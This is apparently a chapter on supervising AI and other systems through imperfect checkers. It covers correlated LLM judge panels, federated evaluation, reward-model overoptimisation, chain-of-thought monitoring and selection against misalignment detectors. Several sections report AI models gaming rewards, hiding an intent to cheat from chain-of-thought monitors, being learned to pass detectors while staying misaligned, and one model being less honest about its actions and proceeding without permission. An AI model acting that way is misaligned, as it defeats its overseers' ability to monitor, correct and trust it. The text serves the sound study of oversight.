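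A checker can also share errors with the monitored system. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The markers gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the answering model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One large model from Alibaba marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in the same family as correct, but only 67% from a Meta model that scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version. Using a different model as the checker does not remove this bias if the two models make similar mistakes. The same concern applies when a model analyses an incident in which it took part.

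### How many votes a panel is worth

Studies from 2026 measured the problem for panels of models that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics:

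k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of voters and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, about the same as the best single model (71.8%) and far below the 94% that independent models with the same error rates would have reached.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the models' answers may be defensible readings. But ambiguity cannot fully explain the overlap, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 2.0 on a separate test with definite answers.

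Other panels gave similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports about two effective votes from 32 models, though on sentence pairs from the same collection Kohli used. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 model-and-prompt combinations checking product data gave 2.6 effective votes, and in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten openly available models gave 3.5. All of these tasks involve short texts and fixed labels, and the correlation may differ for long records of an agent's work.

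The number of effective votes can also make a panel look safer than it is. In the example with ten checkers and a 5% blind spot, the correlation between errors is only 0.21, and the formula gives 3.5 effective votes. That many independent checkers would all miss a violation about 0.4% of the time, while the actual panel does so about 5% of the time. The formula describes how much the votes vary on average across cases, so a supervisor worried about unanimous misses has to count them separately.

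### What different checkers can repair

Choosing models from different developers helps a little. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, 21 voters would be equivalent to 1.8 independent votes within a family and 2.7 across families. Kohli found an even smaller difference, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

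A supervisor may gain more from checkers that make different errors, even if each is less accurate. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, replacing some of the six most accurate models with models ranked 15th or lower improved the panel, because the most accurate models largely duplicated one another. The same effect appeared in the two-sensor example, where worse individual thresholds gave a better joint decision.

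Better ways of combining votes have had limited success. Kohli tried several, including one that weighted models by their known accuracy, and the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. On 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer. The majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Voting can still do better than any one model, as it did in *SynthAVE*. A supervisor also needs cases with known answers to find out which model is best.

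The supervisor can at least use disagreement among the models to decide which cases to check. In Kohli's main test, the models split on 681 of the 1,000 pairs. If people settled all of those correctly, 29 errors would remain among the 319 unanimous verdicts. No way of counting votes could separate these errors from the 290 correct verdicts, because the models agreed unanimously on both.

To reduce such errors, the supervisor has to remove their common cause, which may lie outside the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of automated grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident errors. It suggests that the causes may include similar training, overly literal reading, and conventions missing from the grading instructions. If every checker misreads "stay within the assigned task"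 in the same way, a clearer definition will help more than another model. If an agent's transcript is misleading, a checker that reads network logs instead may catch problems that every reader of the transcript misses. These panel studies did not test that arrangement, but it is closer to sensor theory, which assumes that each sensor takes its own reading.

The supervisor should test any mix of checkers together on the same known violations and count how many violations get past all of them. Ten checkers that each miss 20% could jointly miss anywhere from none to 20%. If no known violation gets past all ten, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the joint miss rate.

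## Phones that test a shared model and report only numbers

The panels of language models in the previous section failed together partly because they all judged the same text. Phones that test a shared model each use different data, so the main risk is that the combined report hides how much their results differ.

In *federated evaluation*, a company's server sends a learned model to many phones. Each phone tests the model on its owner's private data, and the server receives only numbers, often just an average. The company is the supervisor, the model is the monitored system, and the testing program on each phone is a local checker. The condition being checked is that the model works well enough for the people who use it. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that testing a model is trivial when one server holds all the data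 but hard when the data stay private.

### One round on Apple's phones

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Apple built to tune speech recognition and later used for news recommendations. Each round has five steps.

1. Developers publish a task, which contains the model or settings to test, the types of device that qualify, and the probability that a qualifying phone takes part.
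2. A phone whose owner has opted in downloads the list of tasks while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and picks a suitable one at random.
3. The phone runs the model on stored records of its owner's past interactions and compares the output with the right answers.
4. It sends the resulting metrics to Apple, whose servers strip out identifiers such as the IP address.
5. The task ends after a set time or once enough results have arrived, and the developers' scripts combine them.

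Apple stored each phone's result separately, without identifiers, so developers could compute any summary they liked. Google's system at the time stored only the combined result, which left less for an intruder in the data centre to find.

The third step is difficult if the phone does not have the right answers. It can record whether the owner tapped a news headline, but for speech it would need a correct transcript, and the owner's corrections cover only the errors they noticed. Apple therefore used a second learned model to estimate how likely each word was to be correct. The team gave this model mainly inputs that personalisation hardly affects, such as the duration of words, which should make it less likely to share errors with the system it tests.

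On 3,654 requests that people had transcribed, the estimated error rate was 12.1% and the true rate was 12.0%. On the phones, the estimate settled at about 13% once the sample reached 100,000 requests. The team traced the gap to a flaw in its own test set, which the company could read. Someone had removed recordings that contained only background noise.

Apple could also do a kind of spot check, because its servers received the final transcripts of live requests. Human graders listened to a sample. On 1,504 requests where the phone had contributed personal vocabulary, personalisation reduced errors from 24.4% to 20.1% of words. In live tests of the news settings, daily article views rose by only about 2% after each of two tuning runs, although the runs had cut the prediction loss on phones by 86% and 23%.

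### What an average hides

Suppose a keyboard model has an accuracy of 0.95 on 95% of phones and 0.50 on the other 5%, perhaps because their owners write in a dialect. The average is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.9275.

Suppose one phone in twenty has a keyboard that is wrong half the time, and the other phones have an average accuracy of 0.95. The average for the whole fleet is 0.9275, the same as if every phone had an accuracy of 0.9275. Adding more phones does not help distinguish the two fleets, because their averages are the same.

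Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, found a real case in which the average was a poor guide. Phones with Google's keyboard tested the shared model, adapted a copy to their owners' typing, tested the copy, and reported the change in accuracy. In one comparison, a low learning rate (which makes the model change less with each example) gave an average gain of 0.018, and a high one gave 0.015. But the high rate gave 39% of users a gain of at least 0.02, compared with 29% for the low rate. It also produced more large losses, which the averages alone don't show, so the better setting depends on how much those losses matter.

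For some metrics, averaging the phones' results gives the wrong overall figure. Suppose two phones each check 100 messages for spam. One flags a single message, correctly, so its precision is 1. The other flags 99 messages, 33 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.33. The average is 0.67, but only 34 of the 100 flags were correct, so the overall precision is 0.34.

Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, measured this discrepancy in experiments with four participants. Averaging the participants' scores on a version of precision gave results up to 0.39 away from the score for the pooled data. Averaging plain accuracy, weighted by the number of examples, always gave the exact pooled figure. They propose that participants send quantities that can be added up, such as the numbers of correct and incorrect flags, and that the server compute the metric from the totals.

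### How much noise an average contains

If only 50 randomly chosen phones report, the average also depends on which 50 are chosen. In the fleet with the failing 5%, the standard deviation of accuracy across phones is 0.45 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.098. The average of 50 phones has a standard error of 0.098/√50, or about 0.014.

The company may add further noise on purpose, because even an average reveals something about each contributor. A randomised report is *ε-differentially private* if changing one phone's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For ε = 1 this factor is about 2.7, and a smaller ε means more privacy. One phone's accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so it can change the average of 50 phones by at most 1/50. The standard method, which Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, also use, adds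 noise from a Laplace distribution with scale

(largest possible change) / ε = 0.02.

Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 0.028, which is twice the sampling error. Combined, the two have a standard deviation of about 0.032.

Large failures can still be detected despite this noise. A faulty update that took every phone from 0.95 to 0.50 would lower the average by 0.45. The same drop on a fifth of the phones would lower it by 0.09, which would usually stand out. But on 5% of phones it would lower the average by only 0.0225, which is less than the combined error, and there is an 8% chance that the sample would contain no affected phones.

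With 5,000 phones, the sampling error falls to 0.0014 and the privacy noise to 0.0003. The company would then notice the drop but could not tell it from a slight decline on every phone.

### What histograms and subgroups recover

A histogram can distinguish these two cases. Each phone reports which band its accuracy falls in, and the server counts the phones in each band. With 5,000 phones, about 250 would appear near 0.50. Each phone needs enough test examples for this to work, since a phone that tests only ten words may well measure 0.8 when its true accuracy is 0.93.

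Privacy noise distorts a large fleet's histogram very little. Changing one phone's data can move it from one band to another, which changes two counts by one each. At ε = 1, the noise in each count therefore has scale 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8 phones, however many phones take part. That is small next to a count of 250, but with 50 phones the low band would hold only two or three, about the same size as the noise.

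A histogram shows that some phones are failing but not whose they are. Phones can also report a label, such as keyboard language, so the server can compute an average for each group. If the 250 failing phones share a language, the privacy noise in their average is only about 0.006, and the failure is obvious. For a group of ten phones, the noise would be 0.14.

Subgroup averages work only if somebody suspected in advance that language might matter. Each further breakdown reuses the same phones, so the simplest way to keep the overall privacy guarantee is to divide ε among the breakdowns. With ten breakdowns, each gets ε = 0.1 and ten times as much noise. Splitting also adds noise to the layered histograms in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025), where each phone divides its privacy budget equally across the layers.

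### Choosing a model from noisy scores

Noise matters more when a company compares many versions of a model and keeps the best, because a lucky score can decide the choice. Kuo and colleagues simulated this with two image datasets and two text datasets. For each dataset, they trained 128 versions of a model with different *hyperparameters* (settings such as the learning rate). In each trial, a simple search compared 16 versions on a sample of devices and chose the one with the best score. They then measured the chosen version's true error on all the test devices, which numbered between 100 and about 10,000.

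They examined four sources of noise:

- **Small samples.** Using few devices raised the chosen model's median error by up to 8 percentage points on one image dataset and up to 2 on the others. About 100 devices were enough to avoid most of this loss, although on the first dataset that meant all of them.
- **Differences between users.** Small samples did more harm when the devices held different kinds of data.
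- **Biased participation.** When devices on which a model did well were more likely to report, the chosen model's error on the first dataset reached 90%, no better than guessing among its ten classes. Some versions were perfect on a few devices and poor on the rest.
- **Privacy noise.** At ε = 1, with fewer than 1% of devices reporting, the search did about as well as picking a version at random.

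The privacy result follows from dividing ε among the comparisons. With 16 versions and 50 phones, the noise in each score has scale 16/50 and a standard deviation of 0.45, which is large for an accuracy between 0 and 1. Kuo and colleagues note that more sophisticated private methods may need less noise. They also found that a company can often do better by choosing the settings on similar public data, though a badly matched dataset can lead to worse settings than a random choice.

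Companies do not control which phones are available, so the phones that report may be a biased sample. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that in 38 days of training a Japanese keyboard model, Google's older system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. These figures are for training, but evaluation on phones depends on similar conditions. The formula for sampling error assumes that every phone is equally likely to report, so it does not account for this bias.

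### Hiding each phone's report

Privacy noise protects people from whoever reads the published result. *Secure aggregation* also hides each phone's number from the server that computes the total. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds it to its report and the other subtracts it. Suppose phones A, B and C got 95, 95 and 50 of 100 predictions right. A and B agree on 312, A and C on 48, and B and C on 701.

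| Phone | Correct predictions | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | +312 + 48 | 455 |
| B | 95 | −312 + 701 | 484 |
| C | 50 | −48 − 701 | −699 |
| Total | 240 | 0 | 240 |

The server learns that the total is 240 and nothing else. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked number looks completely random. They can also work when some phones drop out. The server can collect a histogram the same way, by adding up the phones' counts for each bar. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) extends the approach to precision, recall and other common metrics.

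The work grows quickly with the number of phones, because 100 phones form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. In 2021 Paulik and colleagues gave this growth as one reason the protocol was limited to groups of hundreds of devices. Secure aggregation also does not replace privacy noise, because if A and B shared their results with the server, the server could subtract them from the total and recover C's 50.

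The main drawback for supervision is that the server can no longer check individual reports. Apple's developers could have looked through the stored results for implausible values. Under secure aggregation, C's report of −699 is as plausible as any other number, whether or not C is honest. In a group of 50 phones with a true average of 0.93, a single phone that reports an accuracy of −10 lowers the average to about 0.71, and the server cannot find out which phone did it.

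### Proofs that a report is well formed

Cryptographers have a partial solution, which lets servers check that a hidden number lies in the permitted range. In *Prio* (2017), a system by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, each phone splits its number into random-looking shares and sends one to each of several servers. It also sends each server a share of a proof. For a yes-or-no report x, the proof might show that

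x(x − 1) = 0,

which holds only if x is 0 or 1. The servers check this together without learning x. They then add up the shares they hold from all valid reports and combine their sums to get the total.

With five servers, this method took 5.7 times as long as collecting the data with no privacy protection, while a system that used an older type of proof took 267 times as long. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, a draft internet specification by Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026), describes a successor called Prio3. No server sees an individual phone's number as long as at least one server follows the protocol honestly.

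A range proof limits how far each false report can shift the average. If every accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, one phone among 50 can shift it by at most 0.02. But the proof does not show that the reported accuracy is true. If the failing 5% of phones all reported 0.95 instead of 0.50, every proof would pass and the average of 0.95 would hide the failures.

A phone that estimates its own errors, as Apple's did for speech, may underestimate them for a dialect and send a wrong number even if nobody is dishonest. Apple let only genuine devices take part, which makes it harder to fake a phone but does not correct wrong estimates. To detect these mistakes, the company would need volunteers who let it compare their phones' reports with the underlying data.

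### Moving the test into a sealed server

Newer systems process more of the data on companies' servers, inside *trusted execution environments*. This hardware encrypts its memory so that the server's operator cannot read it, and gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running. *Scaling Federated Systems at Meta* (Aketi and Srinivas, 2025) describes how Meta uses such hardware in an analytics system designed for billions of devices.

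*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google already runs. Phones upload encrypted data along with a policy that states which programs may process it. Only those programs can obtain the decryption keys, and the system releases only noisy totals. In one application, a small language model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and analysts receive the approximate share of each topic.

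Anyone can verify privacy by inspecting the permitted programs in a public log, but they cannot verify accuracy this way. The policy does not set the language model's instructions, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the model answers. If the model filed medical conversations under "work", the published topic shares would be wrong, though still private. Google's analysts could not open the transcripts to check for such errors, so they would have to test the model on other transcripts whose topics they knew.

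Daly and colleagues describe a 2026 version that can also train and evaluate models on the uploaded data. Phones now only have to upload their data, which rarely fails, and the Japanese keyboard model had 17.8 million uploads available after about six days. But the phone's policy fixes the permitted programs before the upload, and the keys expire, after 30 days in one example, so a supervisor cannot use old data to answer a question that comes up later.

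Google also compared an English model from this system with its predecessor in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the share of suggestions that users changed stayed about the same. The sampling error is tiny with so many devices, but the keyboard could still have got worse for a group of users without changing the averages noticeably.

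## Training a system on its evaluator's score

The experiments on phones showed that when a company compares many versions of a model, a lucky score can decide which one it keeps. The problem is larger when the company also trains the model to score well. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

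The reward model is a local checker that assigns each answer one number. The language model is the monitored system, and the condition is that people would judge its answers to be good. Training is meant to make the answers adapt to the reward model's scores, whereas adaptive input in the counting protocols came from an accident or an attack.

### Picking the answer with the highest score

Scores can overstate quality even without training, if developers generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each score is the true quality plus independent normal noise of equal variance. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has a score of about 3.55 on average, but a true quality of only about 1.77.

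The first figure is the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws, 2.51, times the standard deviation of the report, √2. The second follows from an identity that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for normal noise. When both means are zero, the expected quality of an answer with report r is

r · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

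which is r/2 here. An answer can score highly because it is good or because it is lucky, and if both vary equally, luck accounts for half of a high score on average. The gap between report and quality therefore grows with the winning score, which in turn grows with the number of answers. The winner's report is too high by 1.09 on average with ten answers, and by 2.72 with 10,000.

A random spot check would not reveal this problem, because the reports are right on average across all 100 answers and only the report on the selected answer is systematically too high. To find the error, the supervisor has to check selected answers.

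In this example, choosing from more answers still always helps, though the improvement is smaller than reported. That changes if the evaluator has a rare flaw. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something that makes the evaluator score it 10, although its true quality is −1.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's report, noise only | Winner's true quality, noise only | Winner's true quality, noise and flaw |
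|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −1.00 |

The flaw hardly matters when there are only ten answers to choose from, because a flawed answer is rarely among them. But a set of 10,000 almost certainly contains one, and it gets the highest score.

### Measuring the rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a system optimises its evaluator's score. Having people judge quality at every stage would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" evaluator. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" evaluators, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored those answers with the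 gold evaluator.

They optimised the proxy's score in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, as in the example above. In *reinforcement learning*, the proxy's score is the reward, and training changes the model itself to increase that score.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals

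log n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 3.6 for the best of 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R, measured from the original model's average, closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. True quality rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The formulas put the peak in true quality at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, with a height of α²/(4β), and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

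If α were 1 and β were 0.2 in best-of-n sampling, true quality would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to the best of about 1,400 answers. It would return to its starting value at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

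Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same data helped little. Random guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

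A monitored system with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. But the team tried only these two sizes, and warned that their formulas may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator, which theirs could not.

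### Why the score stops tracking quality

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise mostly reduces α, so true quality rises less than the proxy's score suggests. Noise that meets the conditions of their identity cannot by itself make true quality fall. They attribute most of the fall, and so most of β, to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the optimised model will eventually write answers that are far too long.

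One sample question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

The gold evaluator was therefore also an imperfect judge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. The second gap adds to the first, and Gao and colleagues name leaving it out as the main limitation of their work.

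### What later work confirmed and revised

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model, as in *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Removing the local checker therefore does not solve the problem, because training still relies on the same limited set of comparisons.

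*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data to the formula. It used a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models with 0.6 to 4 billion. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developers allow, performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

As in the earlier formulas, the first gains grow with the square root of the KL divergence. But once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no benefit, and only more comparisons can raise the limit, which they do very slowly. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the best achievable performance requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from 10,000 comparisons to 10¹⁶. The formula fitted the experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%), though it describes a plateau where Gao and colleagues found a decline.

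### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to limit the optimisation. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, widening the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. A limit that works for one method may also be wrong for another, because reinforcement learning reaches the same proxy score at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does.

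Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and replace the proxy. If they do this k times at equal distances, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the final quality rises by

β · d · log k.

Four rounds would therefore add about 1.4βd. Gao and colleagues derived this gain by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, but they did not test it. The gain does not change the loss from ordinary noise.

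A third option is to average several evaluators' scores. In the best-of-100 example, averaging four evaluators with independent noise would raise the winner's true quality from 1.77 to 2.24. With a perfect evaluator, it would be 2.51. If the evaluators' errors had a correlation of 0.39, as Kohli found for a panel of language models, averaging four would raise it only to 2.02, and adding more could not raise it above 2.13. Gao and colleagues did not test such ensembles, but they note that reward models may be substantially correlated.

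Limiting the optimisation works best if developers know where true quality peaks. They cannot find the peak from the proxy's score, because that score keeps rising after it. They need a separate measure that the training does not push up.

### Keeping a check out of training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits earn the same score in training. Developers can tell them apart by testing the agent with the coin somewhere else, but if they train on that test, the agent may just learn the new position.

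Separate tests can also show that a model learned more than how to score well with its grader. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, OpenAI trained a model on conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness. The model then improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, which included tests for deception and flattery. This is good evidence that the training generalised, unless the benchmarks share errors with the grader used in training.

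One check that AI companies particularly try to protect is reading a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes while working on a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the grader rewards both equally.

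In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the evidence that developers should have before they continue reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Monitors can still read it, but their findings do not affect the reward.

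The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen some chains of thought during the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough such pressure would do damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

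A supervisor therefore needs evidence from the training records that a withheld check stayed out of the reward. Outsiders may soon examine such evidence at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company signed an agreement with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to relevant training data and records of interventions in training. They will assess, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers.

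Even a check that never enters the reward can become less informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not appear to make models much harder to monitor. OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do reason in text. Better text prediction and some design changes improve the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

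### Selecting models by a withheld check

Developers still look at checks withheld from training when they decide which model to release, so they are arguably still optimising against those checks, only more slowly. For example, OpenAI recently cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

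*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replies to this objection with an example. Suppose 10% of the developers' training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims they intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 900 are misaligned, and 90 from each group pass. If the developers discard every model that fails, half of the rest are aligned.

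Suppose they instead train each failing model until it passes, and this only teaches the model to hide its fault. All 1,000 models then pass, but only 10% are aligned, so passing the test no longer gives any evidence of alignment. Selection avoids this problem because it does not change the models.

In practice, the choice is often less clear-cut. If developers discard nine of every ten failing models and superficially patch the tenth in this way, about 35% of the models that pass are aligned. The post acknowledges that developers normally use earlier results to decide what to try next, so their search is more efficient than drawing models at random. OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether the failed tests remain informative about the next version depends on how closely OpenAI aims the new training at them.

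Selection also cannot make up for a weak test or a lack of good candidates. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reader of the post adds that the ideas may succeed or fail together. If none of them works, repeated selection just finds a misaligned model that passes.

It is not always best to withhold a check from training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to the post, argues that ordinary training goals already overlap with many measures of alignment, and that some checks do more good when used in training. OpenAI's guidelines make a similar division, recommending that graders penalise attempts to exploit test environments but not see the chain of thought.

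The reply to the objection is convincing as long as developers try few candidates and do not train them to pass. Picking one of ten independently trained models gives a KL divergence of only 1.4, by the formula for best-of-n sampling. But the selected model's score is still too high on average, for the same reason as in the best-of-100 example, so the supervisor should not treat it as an unbiased measure of that model.

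A second test that wasn't used to select the model can help. In the post's example, a model that passes one test has a 50% chance of being aligned. Passing a second test raises this to 90% if that test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. If the second test passes exactly the same misaligned models as the first, the chance stays at 50%. Developers can also build new tests from failures found in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures before partly restoring access.

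## Anthropic's summaries of computer-use traffic

Developers can build tests from failures that occur in use only if someone reads the usage records. In February 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a monitor that uses language models to do most of this reading. One model summarises each interaction between a user and Claude, Anthropic's language model. Another step condenses hundreds of these summaries into a report on what the user is doing.

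A supervisor learns far more from such a report than from a single bit or a score, but the report is harder to verify. Each round of summarising can also lose or distort information. An earlier experiment on novels shows how these errors build up.

### OpenAI's experiment with books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to train a language model to summarise whole novels, using people's judgments of its summaries. Because people took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, the team split the task so that the people training the model never had to read a whole one.

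1. A fixed program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 *tokens* each (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees its summaries of the preceding passages, for context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats, usually for two more levels, until one summary covers the whole book.

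The final summary has at most 384 tokens, so it is about 300 times shorter than the book.

People wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two written by the model. At the upper levels, they checked a summary against the summaries directly below it, not against the book. If a lower summary wrongly reported a character's death, an upper summary that repeated the mistake would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues thought letting people consult the book might have limited such errors, but it would have complicated the work, and their models could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time.

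For the final evaluation, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were still much worse than those written by people.

### How errors grow up the tree

Summaries of whole books received clearly lower ratings than any single step, because they contained the errors of every level. If each of four levels keeps an important detail with probability 0.9, the final summary keeps it about 66% of the time. A supervisor who checked each step against its direct input would find every step 90% reliable and could miss that the final summary had lost about a third of the important details.

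Some errors come from a lack of context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model had only that passage and described the request as a marriage proposal. The higher levels could not correct this because their input did not include the original text.

Summaries also lose information that is spread thinly across a text. Small signs of growing resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they form a main theme of the book. A better summariser would not necessarily fix this, since each omission is reasonable by itself.

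A summary can also include things that are not in the record. When the team renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although that character had been renamed too. A model that summarises logs could similarly report what usually happens instead of what happened.

It helps to give the summariser the reader's question in advance. In a small test with 100 questions about books and films, the ordinary summaries contained a correct answer to 10. When the model was given the question at every level of summary, the number rose to 29. But each new question requires another pass through the whole text.

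### What later work found

Omissions remained common in later systems. *BooookScore* (2023) compared merging summaries in a tree with updating one running summary, and found that omissions were the most frequent error with both methods. Merging in a tree produced fewer errors of every type except inconsistencies.

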